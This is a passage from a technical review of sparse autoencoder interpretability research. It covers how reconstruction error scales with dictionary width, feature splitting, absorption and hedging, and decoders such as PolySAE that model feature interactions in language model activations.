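The flat line comes from two middle layers. Engels and colleagues also examined layers 5 and 19 of the smaller Gemma model and layers 9 and 31 of the larger one. In these layers, nonlinear FVU fell somewhat as width grew, although they call this uncertain because fewer dictionaries are available. The nonlinear error may therefore not always stay constant, even within one family of models, and extending the line beyond a million latents assumes that the trend in two layers will continue.

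Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, looked for a constant in the total error across all 68 layers of the two Gemma models. They measured the errors of 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries on new text. Most layers had only two widths in common, too few to estimate a constant. In the six layers with at least three usable widths, they fitted Gao and colleagues' formula and found a constant in each. At five of the six, this formula did better on a standard score that penalises extra parameters than three alternatives, including a sum of two power laws with no constant.

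The constants also explain much of the difference between layers. In the three layers of Gemma 2 2B, the part of the error that depends on width fell with an exponent of 0.38 to 0.40. When Zaher and colleagues left out the constant, the exponents ranged from 0.12 to 0.23. Layers where widening seems to help less may simply have a larger constant.

These results strengthen the case that the curves flatten, but Zaher and colleagues used the same family of dictionaries as Engels and colleagues, so this is not an independent replication. They also did not split the error into linear and nonlinear parts. In Gemma Scope, training did not increase in proportion to width, and the widest dictionaries are the furthest from convergence. Too little training raises the error at the largest widths, and this increase is easy to mistake for a constant. Zaher and colleagues removed points where a wider dictionary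 had a higher error than a narrower one, most of them at the two largest widths, but this does not correct points where undertraining raised the error by a smaller amount.

They attribute the constant partly to curvature. A small region of a curved surface is nearly flat, so a few directions can describe it well, but further away the surface bends out of the plane those directions span. To test this, they built 150 artificial manifolds, varying dimension and curvature independently, and trained dictionaries of 256 to 4,096 latents on each. Among manifolds of at least seven dimensions, dimension was the main predictor of how fast the error fell with width, and curvature was the main predictor of the error that remained at 4,096 latents. The dictionaries reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly. In the six Gemma layers with a fitted constant, those with higher estimated curvature and dimension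 had larger constants, although three layers per model is very little evidence.

Curvature does not imply a permanent limit either, because a dictionary can approximate a curved feature more and more finely with additional latents, as Shi and colleagues point out. Zaher and colleagues make no claim about infinite width, but say that the remaining error falls only slowly as width increases. A curved manifold would then look much like noise on a scaling curve, since adding latents would reduce the error very little in practice.

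*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) also split reconstruction error into linear and nonlinear parts, using dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 9B with only clinical text. These dictionaries had a smaller error than Gemma Scope's, and a linear map could predict less of it. We would expect this if part of the linear error comes from features that are too rare in general text to get a latent but common enough in medical text. Narrowing the subject matter therefore had much the same effect as widening the dictionary, and some nonlinear error remained in both cases.

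### How much the errors affect the language model

In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported results on GPT-2 that seemed to show that even a small reconstruction error can remove something the language model depends on. Replacing an activation with its reconstruction changed the next-token predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. Gurnee called the errors pathological. Random errors should not have had such a large effect, so the result suggested that dictionaries were systematically missing something important.

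The result depends on how the random direction is chosen. Activations vary much more along some directions than others. A uniformly chosen direction points mostly where real activations barely vary, and GPT-2 is less sensitive to changes there. Heimersheim and Mendel had therefore tried moving each activation towards another activation. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) explain in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that this comparison has the opposite fault. Moving from $x$ towards $x_1$ means adding a multiple of $x_1 - x$, which also subtracts part of the original activation, and this subtraction alone has a large effect.

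Lee and Heimersheim's baseline uses the difference between two unrelated activations, $x_1 - x_2$. If activations are sums of features, this difference is also a weighted sum of feature directions, but it does not depend on $x$. In tests on about 2 million tokens in GPT-2 Small, reconstruction errors still did much more damage than uniformly random changes of the same size. The damage was generally similar to that from the new baseline, and nearly identical at layer 6. Results at other layers varied considerably, and they do not explain why.

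Lee and Heimersheim also drew artificial activations from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. These artificial activations contain no sparse features and no interactions, but differences between them affected the model almost as much as differences between real activations. Most of the apparent pathology therefore needs no special explanation such as non-linear structure, because an error does about this much damage if it lies in the directions where activations normally vary.

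Engels and colleagues found a compatible result when they ran Gemma 2 9B on reconstructions with either the linear or the nonlinear error added back. Each part restored roughly as much of the lost performance as its size would predict, with perhaps slightly more from the linear error. The nonlinear error therefore does harm the model's predictions, but not unusually so for its size.

A direction's variance is an imperfect guide to its importance. Shi and colleagues describe an ordinary dictionary that devoted 593 latents to the highest-variance direction at one site in a model, although changing the activation along that direction had almost no effect after the first token. A dictionary trained to preserve the model's output used two latents for that direction.

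In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) found that a dictionary can have a higher reconstruction error and still preserve more of the model's performance. They worked with four layers of Pythia-1.4B. For each layer after the first, they used a linear map to predict its activations from those of the previous chosen layer, then trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents only on the prediction error. The combined reconstructions explained 78% to 86% of the variance, depending on the number of active latents, compared with 82% to 90% for ordinary dictionaries of the same width.

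Poduval and colleagues then replaced the activations at all four layers at once. When every dictionary received the original activations as input, the new method preserved the model's predictions better at every sparsity level. With 320 active latents, the cross-entropy was 2.40, close to the unmodified model's 2.26. When each dictionary received activations that earlier replacements had changed, ordinary dictionaries did better with very few active latents, and the new ones did better with 160 or 320. The ranking by FVU was the same throughout, so FVU could not be used to predict which method would work better in a given setting.

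## What the extra latents in a larger dictionary represent

Lower reconstruction error shows that a wider dictionary's extra latents are useful, but it doesn't show what they represent. They could represent features that the narrower dictionary missed, finer versions of features it already had, or combinations of features stored as single units.

Bricken and colleagues used the term "feature splitting" for cases where several more specific latents in a larger dictionary replace one general latent in a smaller one. For example, one of their smaller dictionaries had a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, while a larger one had separate latents for the letters, the digits and encoded ASCII characters. Splitting doesn't always follow a strict hierarchy. In GPT-2, a dictionary of 768 latents has one for weekdays in general, and a dictionary of 49,152 has latents for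 individual days. The direction of the general latent is close to the average of the directions for individual days, but the larger dictionary also has some latents that respond to several days.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, found a way to count the latents in a larger dictionary that carry information a smaller one lacks. They used eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with widths doubling from 768 to 98,304. Because a reconstruction is a sum of contributions from each latent, they could add a single latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. The reconstruction error falls if the latent carries new information, and usually rises if the smaller dictionary already represents that information, because the reconstruction then counts it twice.

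They added each latent from the dictionary of 1,536 separately to the dictionary of 768. The result depended largely on how closely the latent's direction matched that of its nearest neighbour in the smaller dictionary. They called a latent novel if its cosine similarity to that neighbour was at most 0.7, and a reconstruction latent otherwise.

| | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| Novel latents | 628 | 29 |
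| Reconstruction latents | 281 | 598 |

One novel latent responded to "make sure". Its nearest neighbour in the smaller dictionary, with a similarity of only 0.35, responded to words such as "suggest" and "note". Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. The full dictionary of 1,536 latents had an error 18% lower than the smaller dictionary's, so the novel latents account for roughly half of the improvement.

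Bussmann and Leask estimate that overall, about 35% of a larger dictionary's latents are novel and 65% repeat or split existing ones. This estimate is rough. In the pair above, the novel share is 43%, and they describe the 0.7 threshold as somewhat arbitrary. If we count every latent that reduced the error as novel, the share rises to 59%, but some of those may be near-duplicates that only correct for shrinkage.

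The threshold can also make a combination look new. A latent that adds three perpendicular features in equal parts has a similarity of only 0.58 with each of them, so it would count as novel. However, adding it to a dictionary that already reconstructed all three well would usually raise the error, and only 29 of the 657 novel latents did that.

The reconstruction latents mainly make the description sparser. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, converted smaller dictionaries into larger ones step by step, from 768 latents to 12,288. At each step they added the novel latents, which lowered the error but raised L0. They then replaced groups of old latents with similar ones from the larger dictionary, which brought L0 back down.

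Bussmann and Leask also tried leaving out the reconstruction latents. They collected only latents that were unlike those already chosen, then retrained the decoder. With 40,214 latents, this stitched dictionary had a lower error than the ordinary one with 98,304. But stitched dictionaries were less sparse. One with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary dictionary of 12,288. Ordinary dictionaries therefore seem to use much of their width to describe the same information with fewer active latents.

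### Taking latents apart

Some latents in the larger dictionaries closely matched several latents in a smaller one. This suggests that the larger dictionaries had combined latents, because a latent produced by splitting should match only one.

To test this, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on the latent directions of another dictionary. They decomposed the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary into 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active for each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

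These decompositions are informative, though far from complete. Given only descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Many meta-latents also closely resembled latents in an ordinary dictionary of size 3,072. Replacing the meta-latents' directions with the nearest ones from that dictionary and retraining the encoder made the reconstruction only slightly worse. So the latents in a wide dictionary are largely sums of directions that also appear in a narrow one.

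But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latent directions. A meta-SAE does not separate the possible sources of the other 45%, which could include features specific to Einstein, interaction terms that none of the parts contributes alone, and information lost in compressing the directions into 2,304 meta-latents.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and advise choosing the size to suit the task. Their evidence comes from two small language models and does not cover dictionaries with millions of latents.

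### Why sparsity favours combinations

Demian Till (2024) predicted this behaviour in the forum post *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* Suppose a model has two common features that often occur together and one rare feature. A dictionary with three latents could use one for each feature. It could also ignore the rare feature and use one latent for each common feature alone and one for the pair. This increases the error when the rare feature occurs, but it activates one latent instead of two when the common features occur together.

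We can use the L1 loss from earlier, with a penalty weight of 0.1, to work out when a latent for a pair of features reduces the loss more than a latent for a rare feature. Suppose the features have perpendicular directions and strength 1. Representing the pair with two latents gives a loss of 0.195, counting both the penalty and the shrinkage it causes. One latent pointing between them gives a loss of 0.139, so it reduces the loss by 0.056 each time the pair occurs. A latent for the rare feature reduces the loss by 0.90 each time that feature occurs. The latent for the pair therefore reduces the total loss more if the pair is more than about 16 times as common as the rare feature. Since some features are thousands of times more common than others, many pairs should be common enough.

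Widening the dictionary to four latents makes room for the three features and the pair. Till accepts this solution for a pair whose strengths always have the same ratio. If the ratio varies, a dictionary can keep lowering its loss by adding latents for different mixtures, and the rare feature may still not get its own latent. Even with a dictionary wide enough for everything, a researcher would have a huge number of latents and no way to tell which are features and which are combinations.

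Till thinks that much of the feature splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity* produces latents for combinations of features. A dictionary of 512 latents had one for "the" in mathematical prose, while a dictionary of 16,384 had one for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. The language model might represent only the word and the topic, as separate features that add together.

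Researchers then tested the prediction on a toy model that compressed four known features into two dimensions. The features were split into two groups of two, and every input contained one feature from each group. Autoencoders trained on the compressed activations mostly learned pairs made up of one feature from each group, even when the strengths of the two features varied independently. When three-quarters of the inputs instead contained a single feature, more autoencoders found the original features, but not reliably.

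The experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears. The toy model stored the two features in each group in opposite directions, so the two-feature activations filled a square, with the pairs along its diagonals. Those activations gave no reason to treat the sides as more fundamental than the diagonals. One critic therefore argued that the autoencoder had succeeded, because it found the main directions in the data. The experimenters accepted much of this criticism. Learning a combination is clearly a mistake only if its parts also occur separately often enough to be identifiable.

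As a remedy, Till proposed penalising latents whose directions overlap. A reader tried such a penalty in a quick test on a one-layer model, and the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828 at similar sparsity. But the penalty did not help autoencoders find the original features in the four-feature toy model.

### Absorption and hedging

Sparsity can also make a general latent stop responding to some examples of the feature it represents. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary that responded to words starting with S, but not to "short". A different latent, which responded only to "short" and its variants, was active instead.

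The missing "starts with S" information was in the "short" latent. A linear classifier gave the direction for "starts with S". The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with it, about a fifth of the main latent's, but the "short" latent was about five times as strongly active, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". Once the "starts with S" direction was removed from the latent, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect.

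Chanin and colleagues use the term absorption for cases where the latent for one feature also takes on the direction of another. Describing "short" faithfully would take two latents, one for its first letter and one for the word. But if the word's latent also carries the letter's direction, that latent alone reconstructs the input just as well. They reproduced the effect with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, its latent absorbed the other's direction.

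Widening a dictionary makes absorption worse, because it leaves more room for specific latents like the one for "short". Absorption rates rose with both width and sparsity in Gemma dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Shi and colleagues put the highest average rates at about 0.35. The metric probably underestimates the problem, since it counts only cases where the general latent doesn't activate at all and one specific latent clearly dominates. Ordinary splitting can be harmless by comparison. For example, another Gemma dictionary had separate latents for words starting with "l" and "L", and combining them recovers the general feature.

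Narrow dictionaries have the opposite problem, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. If a dictionary has no latent for a feature, it can reduce its error by mixing some of that feature into the latent for a correlated feature. In the paper's simplest example, the dictionary has one latent, and a second feature is present on 20% of the inputs that contain the first. The latent points mostly towards the first feature and partly towards the second. This makes the reconstruction slightly wrong on every input but lowers the average squared error.

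They saw the same thing in Gemma 2 2B when they added one latent to a trained dictionary of 8,192 and continued training. The new latent responded to links to CSS files, which set the style of a web page. An existing latent for "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links, lost more of the new latent's direction than any other. It had apparently contained some of the CSS feature until that feature got its own latent.

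Measured hedging fell steeply as dictionaries widened from 128 to 65,536 latents, but it did not reach zero at any width. Hedging should also affect interactions between features. A product of two features occurs only when both are present, so if a dictionary has no latent for the product, its latents for the two features should tilt towards the product's direction.

Researchers therefore can't avoid both problems by choosing the right width. Matryoshka autoencoders, which require the first few latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, reduce absorption. But those first latents work like a narrow dictionary, so hedging increases. Chanin and colleagues got better results on several benchmarks by giving the narrower levels less weight in the loss, although both problems remained.

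### The best possible dictionary

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to the training loss. Dorrell ignores the encoder and derives conditions that the latents' strengths and directions must satisfy to minimize the sum of squared error and L1 penalty.

For two latents that are each sometimes inactive, the main condition reduces to

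$$\min_{f_1=0} \frac{f_2}{\bar f_2} \;\le\; 1-\cos\theta \;\le\; \max_{f_1=0} \frac{f_2}{\bar f_2}$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the latents' directions, $\bar f_2$ is the average strength of latent 2, and the minimum and maximum cover the inputs on which latent 1 is inactive. Independent, sparse features easily satisfy the condition because latent 2 takes its full range of values while latent 1 is off. But suppose latent 1 represents dogs and latent 2 represents labradors. Whenever the dog latent is off, the labrador latent is off too, so the minimum and maximum are both zero. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, so the two latents must have the same direction. A dictionary with separate latents for dogs and labradors therefore cannot be optimal.

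Turning the labrador latent's direction slightly towards the dog direction, and lowering the dog latent's strength to compensate, keeps the reconstruction the same but reduces total activity. This works because a labrador is always a dog, so there is always some dog activity to lower. If labradors sometimes appeared without the dog feature, the change would add an unwanted piece of the dog direction that the inactive dog latent could not cancel.

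Repeating this change gives the dictionary either a latent for every breed, each containing the dog direction (splitting), or latents for some breeds and one for all remaining dogs (absorption). In both cases the latents are mutually exclusive, so the condition holds.

Dorrell's examples are hierarchies, but the condition also applies to interactions. A product is never active without its two features, just as a labrador feature is never active without the dog feature, so a dictionary with separate latents for $a$, $b$ and $ab$ fails the condition. If the three directions are perpendicular and all the strengths are 1, the separate latents have a total strength of 3, while a single latent for the combination has a strength of only $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. So even when a dictionary has room for an interaction term, L1 training favours merging it with the features that produce it.

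Dorrell tested the condition on a GPT-2 dictionary and found no violations in any pair of the 3,700 sufficiently active latents. A separate latent for a product would be active only when another latent was, and none of these latents behaved that way. The same dictionary did violate the condition on French and German text, on code and on activations from other layers, so the test can detect violations. However, the test is lenient, because one strong activation of the labrador latent without the dog latent can be enough to pass, and this is likely to happen by accident somewhere in a large body of text.

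### One latent per datapoint

The loss favors merging larger groups of latents as well as pairs. Whenever two latents with different directions are active on an input, a single latent pointing in the direction of their sum can give the same reconstruction with less total activity. Dorrell shows theoretically that, with unlimited width, a dictionary with one latent per datapoint therefore minimizes the loss. Its reconstruction becomes perfect as the penalty weight approaches zero. Gao and colleagues described such a dictionary as a useless extreme.

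A dictionary can need fewer latents than there are datapoints. One latent can reconstruct all points on the same ray from the decoder's offset, and points very close to the offset need none. In Dorrell's experiment with cross-shaped data, a dictionary of 30 latents used only four, one for each arm. Language model activations are unlikely to fall on so few rays.

Such a dictionary would contain a latent for each blue square the model had seen, but none for "blue" or "square". Shi and colleagues describe a milder case, in which a random dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower loss on a simple distribution than the best dictionary of two latents.

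Real dictionaries are far from this limit, with at most millions of latents for billions of training tokens. Till also doubted that an ordinary encoder could reach it, because latents for neighbouring activations would tend to switch on together. Dorrell's theory avoids this problem by leaving out the encoder. Trained autoencoders may not reach the theoretical optimum even in simple cases. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), 200 autoencoders reconstructed their synthetic training data almost perfectly, but none recovered the full set of features or merged features as the theory predicts.

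If the loss causes merging, changing it should help more than adding latents. *MetaSAEs* (2026) penalises latents that a meta-SAE can decompose. On GPT-2 Large, this produced latents that occurred together less often and were easier to interpret, but reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) adds a penalty that encourages consistency across samples. On Gemma 2 2B, it reduced both absorption and the overlap between latents compared with standard and Matryoshka autoencoders. Both methods improved the latents at a fixed level of sparsity.

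### Storing an interaction without showing it

A larger dictionary can thus capture an interaction in a single latent without showing which parts interact. As with Smith's coloured shapes, a "blue square" latent does not prove that there is an interaction; only its direction can show whether there is one. Suppose "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions $u$ and $v$ of length 1. The latent points along $u + v$ if the model only adds them, and along $u + v + w$ if an interaction contributes an extra vector $w$.

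The difference between these directions can be small. If $w$ is perpendicular to the other two and has length 0.5, it accounts for 11% of the squared length of $u + v + w$. The meta-SAE left 45% of the variance in latent directions unexplained, so an interaction of this size could easily go unnoticed. The comparison also requires good estimates of $u$ and $v$. A wide dictionary may no longer have separate latents for "blue" and "square", and in a narrow dictionary, hedging may have mixed part of $w$ into those latents.

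The combination may be the right unit after all. A language model need not treat the parts as real and the combination as an artefact, even if templates such as "blue square" make that view natural. As Shi and colleagues note, a dictionary can disagree with the list of features that generated the data and still describe the model correctly. If the model has a dedicated direction for a common combination, a dictionary that split it up would be less faithful to the model.

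Albert Einstein and Max Planck were both famous German physicists, so a model that stores facts about Einstein in particular needs something more specific to identify him. A latent for Einstein could represent that identifying information, even though part of its direction comes from more general features.

Excessive splitting may do limited harm even where the model does not use the combination as a unit. In the discussion of Till's post, one reader argued that splitting a feature too much is better than splitting it too little, because researchers can still trace a computation through its pieces. Till replied that the extra pieces may displace rare features, leaving them out of the dictionary entirely.

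An informal experiment on GPT-2 gives some support to both sides. When researchers replaced the latent for Tokyo with the one for Paris, the model's answers about Tokyo's country, continent, language and currency all changed to those for Paris, so a single latent for a city can control all four attributes. But changing only some of the meta-latents switched Tokyo's language to French and its currency to the euro without changing its country or continent, so the model also responds to the parts separately. Not every combination of attributes could be edited this way, and one successful edit relied on a meta-latent for words ending in "-us", which has no obvious connection with France.

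## Experiments that add interaction terms to the decoder

A latent for a combination of features does not show which features interact, so some researchers have changed the decoder to make the reconstruction also depend on products of latent strengths. If language models rely on interactions that a linear sum represents poorly, this decoder should reconstruct activations better than an ordinary one with the same width and L0.

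### How PolySAE works

PolySAE, by Koromilas and colleagues, keeps the ordinary encoder, so each latent still reads one direction of the activation. The decoder gives every latent $i$ a vector $u_i$ and adds these vectors in proportion to the latents' strengths:

$$s = \sum_i f_i\, u_i$$

It then builds the reconstruction from $s$, the squares of its first $R_2$ entries and the cubes of its first $R_3$ entries:

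$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + C_1 s + \lambda_2\, C_2\, (s_{1:R_2})^{\circ 2} + \lambda_3\, C_3\, (s_{1:R_3})^{\circ 3}$$

Training sets the matrices $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ and the numbers $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$. If $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ are both zero, the decoder is an ordinary linear one in which latent $i$ has the direction $C_1 u_i$. For GPT-2 Small, $s$ has 768 entries, and the squares and cubes use the first 64. For the three larger models, they use the first 128.

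Squaring a sum produces products of its parts. Suppose a "star" latent has strength 2 and a "coffee" latent has strength 3, and the first entries of their vectors are 0.5 and 0.4. The first entry of $s$ is $1.0 + 1.2 = 2.2$, and its square is 4.84. The product of the two latents contributes 2.4 of this, and their individual squares contribute the other 2.44. Rendle's factorisation machine subtracts these individual squares, but PolySAE keeps them. PolySAE's quadratic term can therefore change the reconstruction even when only one latent is active, by making that latent's contribution grow faster or slower than its strength, so an improvement from this term would not be enough to show that latents interact.

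After every training step, Koromilas and colleagues also adjust the matrix whose rows are the vectors $u_i$ so that its columns are perpendicular and have length 1. This stops several columns from representing the same pattern.

On GPT-2 Small, PolySAE has about 3% more parameters than an ordinary autoencoder. Most of the roughly 690,000 extra parameters are in $C_1$, whose contribution an ordinary linear decoder could also express. The quadratic and cubic terms account for only about 98,000. Training took 108 minutes instead of 90 and used 10% more GPU memory.

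### Reconstruction error and probing

Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAE on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B, always with 16,384 latents and 64 active. For each model they tried three ways of choosing the active latents: TopK, Matryoshka, and BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents per token across a batch instead of the number for each token. This gave 12 comparisons with ordinary autoencoders trained on the same amount of text (300 million tokens for GPT-2 and 500 million for the others).

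PolySAE's reconstruction error was lower in three of the 12 comparisons, all with Matryoshka, equal in two and higher in seven. The differences were small, and some may be due to rounding, since the errors for Pythia-410M were only 0.03 and 0.04. Cross-entropy recovered never differed by more than 0.3 percentage points.

An ordinary decoder is a special case of PolySAE's, so a perfectly trained PolySAE could not have a higher error on its training data than an ordinary SAE. Overfitting probably doesn't explain the higher errors, because PolySAE adds few parameters and was trained on a lot of text. More likely, training did not find the best solution. The result therefore doesn't rule out interactions in the activations, but it also doesn't support the idea that interaction terms would remove the nonlinear error that persists as dictionaries widen.

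PolySAE did much better on probing, which tests whether individual latents match known properties of text. For each property, such as the language of a speech, the topic of a news story or the profession in a biography, the researchers picked the latent whose average strength differed most between texts with and without it. They trained a simple classifier on that latent alone and scored it by F1, which combines the share of its positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The mean F1 across the 12 comparisons was about 8 points higher with PolySAE.

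Averaged over the three types of encoder, the gain was 11.7 points for GPT-2 Small, 9.5 for Pythia-410M, 8.5 for Pythia-1.4B and only 3.3 for Gemma-2-2B, the largest model. Koromilas and colleagues also report how much F1 rose when the classifier could use five latents. The table covers the TopK autoencoders, and its last column adds those increases to the one-latent scores.

| Model | Squared error, ordinary → PolySAE | F1 with one latent | F1 with five latents |
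|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.52 → 0.55 | 67.1 → 77.9 | 82.3 → 84.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.03 → 0.04 | 71.2 → 77.0 | 81.4 → 86.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.23 → 0.23 | 75.9 → 81.9 | 86.1 → 88.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.59 → 1.65 | 67.7 → 68.4 | 84.6 → 77.6 |

With five latents instead of one, PolySAE's average lead over all 12 comparisons falls from about 8 points to 5.5, and on Gemma-2-2B with TopK the ordinary autoencoder is 7 points ahead. So part of the one-latent gain comes from concentrating in one latent what an ordinary autoencoder spreads over several, and it does not mean that the ordinary dictionary lacked the information. This concentration is still useful for interpretation. Koromilas and colleagues say they expect it because the higher-order terms absorb variation between contexts, so a latent does not have to split into versions for each context.

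The PolySAE paper also measured how far apart a latent's strengths were for different classes of text. It used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one set of values would have to move to match the other. PolySAE's distances were usually 2 to 10 times as large as an ordinary sparse autoencoder's. However, doubling every latent's strength doubles this distance without making the classes easier to tell apart, and PolySAE's latents may work on a larger scale because its decoder is different. The F1 scores are better evidence because a classifier can adjust to the scale.

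### Does the gain come from the interaction terms?

PolySAE adds squares and cubes to the decoder and also rewrites the linear part as $C_1$ times the vectors $u_i$. When Koromilas and colleagues tested some of their design choices on GPT-2 Small, a version with 64 factors reached an F1 of 75.0 without the perpendicularity constraint and 77.9 with it. A linear decoder could use the same constraint, so about 3 of the 11 points gained over the ordinary autoencoder may not come from interactions.

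The other 8 points could come from the quadratic and cubic terms or from the new form of the linear part. The new form can express the same linear decoders as the old one, but it changes the training dynamics and so may lead to different latents. A control would be to train the new decoder with $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ fixed at zero. The published ablations include neither this control nor an even easier check, which is to measure how much a trained PolySAE's error rises when its quadratic term is switched off.

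Raising the number of factors above 64 did not improve reconstruction on GPT-2. Koromilas and colleagues take this as a sign that interactions occupy few dimensions. The result would be the same if the quadratic term contributed little to reconstruction with any number of factors. This second explanation is at least as likely, because PolySAE's error on GPT-2 with TopK was slightly higher than the ordinary autoencoder's.

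### Starbucks and other learned interactions

The best-known example comes from an article about beers brewed with espresso. At the word "Starbucks", PolySAE activated one latent for "star" and another for "coffee" and "tea", and its decoder had a strong interaction between them. The ordinary autoencoder instead activated a latent that responded to companies such as Apple and Google. Koromilas and colleagues conclude that the interaction binds the two parts into the name of a particular company.

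The example is suggestive, but the two latents could have been active simply because the word begins with "Star" and the article is about coffee. To show that the product matters, we would need to know how much it changes the reconstruction at that word and whether the change is in a direction specific to Starbucks. The ordinary dictionary in this comparison also had only 16,384 latents, and a larger one might have a latent for Starbucks.

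In another example, the phrase "weight train" activated a latent for diet and fitness and a latent for "train" and "rail". Here an interaction could help by correcting the railway meaning of the second latent. The ordinary autoencoder did not need this correction because it already had a latent for "training" and "train" that was active at the same word.

To look at interactions more systematically, Koromilas and colleagues calculated a strength for each pair of latents from the decoder's weights:

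$$B_{ij} = \lambda_2\, \lVert C_2\,(u_i \circ u_j) \rVert$$

Here $u_i \circ u_j$ is the elementwise product of the first $R_2$ entries of the two vectors. If the decoder had only learned which latents tend to occur together, $B_{ij}$ should be high for pairs that are often active at the same time. Over a million documents, the correlation between $B_{ij}$ and how often the two latents were active together was only 0.06. The covariance of two latents' strengths in an ordinary autoencoder had a correlation of 0.82 with how often they were active together.

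The contrast is less informative than it looks. Covariance measures joint activity, so it is bound to correlate with how often latents are active together. $B_{ij}$ is computed only from weights, and random weights would also give a correlation near zero. The correlation of 0.06 shows that the decoder has not simply copied the co-occurrence counts, but not whether it has learned anything more meaningful.

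Koromilas and colleagues are particularly interested in feature pairs that interact strongly but rarely occur together. These pairs provide little training signal, so their interaction strengths come mostly from factors the decoder learned on other pairs, and some of these interactions may be spurious.

The 10,000 most active latents form about 50 million pairs, of which 292,361 had a non-negligible interaction strength. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated 70,000 of these. Using the words that most activate each latent and sentences in which both were active, it scored how well the sentences matched the concept implied by the pair. About 12% of the pairs scored above 0.9 out of 1.

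The study has no comparison group, such as pairs that are active together but have negligible interaction strength. Sentences in which a "Canada" latent and a "pipeline" latent are both active will often be about Canadian pipelines, whatever the decoder does with the product of their activations. So the 12% figure is the share of pairs that make sense to the judge, and we can't tell how much of it is due to the interaction terms.

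Taken at face value, the count suggests that a wider linear dictionary could represent pairwise interactions. Only about 0.6% of the possible pairs interact. Giving each of the 292,361 interacting pairs its own latent would make the dictionary about 19 times as wide, with roughly 309,000 latents, and researchers have already trained dictionaries with 16 million. If latents that are active together interact no more often than other pairs, a token with 64 active latents would need only about 12 extra ones. However, the count leaves out triples and the less active latents, and it describes PolySAE's decoder, which may not match GPT-2's own interactions.

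### Steering without the quadratic term

Koromilas and colleagues also tested whether PolySAE's directions can change what GPT-2 writes. They took 27 compound concepts from their list of interactions and wrote 12 neutral prompts for each. While GPT-2 generated text, they added the directions of the concept's two latents, $d_i + d_j$, to its activations and checked how highly it ranked the target word among possible next words.

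GPT-2 without steering continued a prompt about a controversial cross-border pipeline with "Trans-Pacific Partnership". Adding the Canada and oil directions from an ordinary autoencoder produced "Trans Mountain pipeline", and adding PolySAE's directions produced "Keystone XL". Of the 324 prompts, PolySAE's directions improved the target's rank in 230 and worsened it in 3. Their average result was better than that of the ordinary autoencoder's directions for 21 of the 27 concepts.

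These are good results for PolySAE's individual latents, but they don't test its interaction terms. The steering vector is the sum of two first-order directions, so it doesn't include the quadratic or cubic terms. If anything, the experiment shows that a sum can steer towards a compound. A test of the quadratic term would add the pair's interaction direction, $C_2(u_i \circ u_j)$, and compare the effect with that of the sum alone.

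The concepts may also favour PolySAE, since they came from interactions found in its own dictionary. The researchers also estimated a direction for each concept by subtracting GPT-2's average activation on sentences without it from the average on sentences with it. The cosine similarity between this direction and $d_i + d_j$ averaged 0.37 for PolySAE and 0.31 for the ordinary autoencoder, and the two tied on 14 of the 27 concepts. Even PolySAE's sum is therefore far from the estimated direction on average. The difference could come from an interaction or from features that neither latent represents.

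### Identity and integration

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, hypothesizes more broadly that activations encode, in the same space, both which concepts are present (feature identity) and how they combine (feature integration). For example, "surprise" with "birthday" suggests joy, while "surprise" with "diagnosis" suggests anxiety. If so, an ordinary sparse autoencoder would capture the identities but miss the combinations.

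Claflin trained an autoencoder with 50,000 latents on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B. Claflin then trained a second network, a neural factorization machine, to predict the autoencoder's error from how strongly each latent was active. Its linear part gives each latent an additional output vector. Its nonlinear part gives each latent a vector of 300 numbers, combines these vectors using the factorisation that avoids listing every pair of latents, and passes the result through a small neural network.

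The correction reduced the error on held-out text by 23%, from 0.367 to 0.281. The linear part made up 95.5% of the correction by size, and the nonlinear part made up 4.5%. If each part reduced the error in proportion to its size, the nonlinear part accounted for only about 1 percentage point of the 23% reduction.

Claflin next trained the autoencoder and both correction parts together. This reduced the error by 41.3%, from 0.275 for the autoencoder alone to 0.162. Claflin also reported the KL divergence, which measures how far replacing the activations moves the language model's next-token probabilities. The linear part alone reduced the divergence by 50.9%, the nonlinear part alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%.

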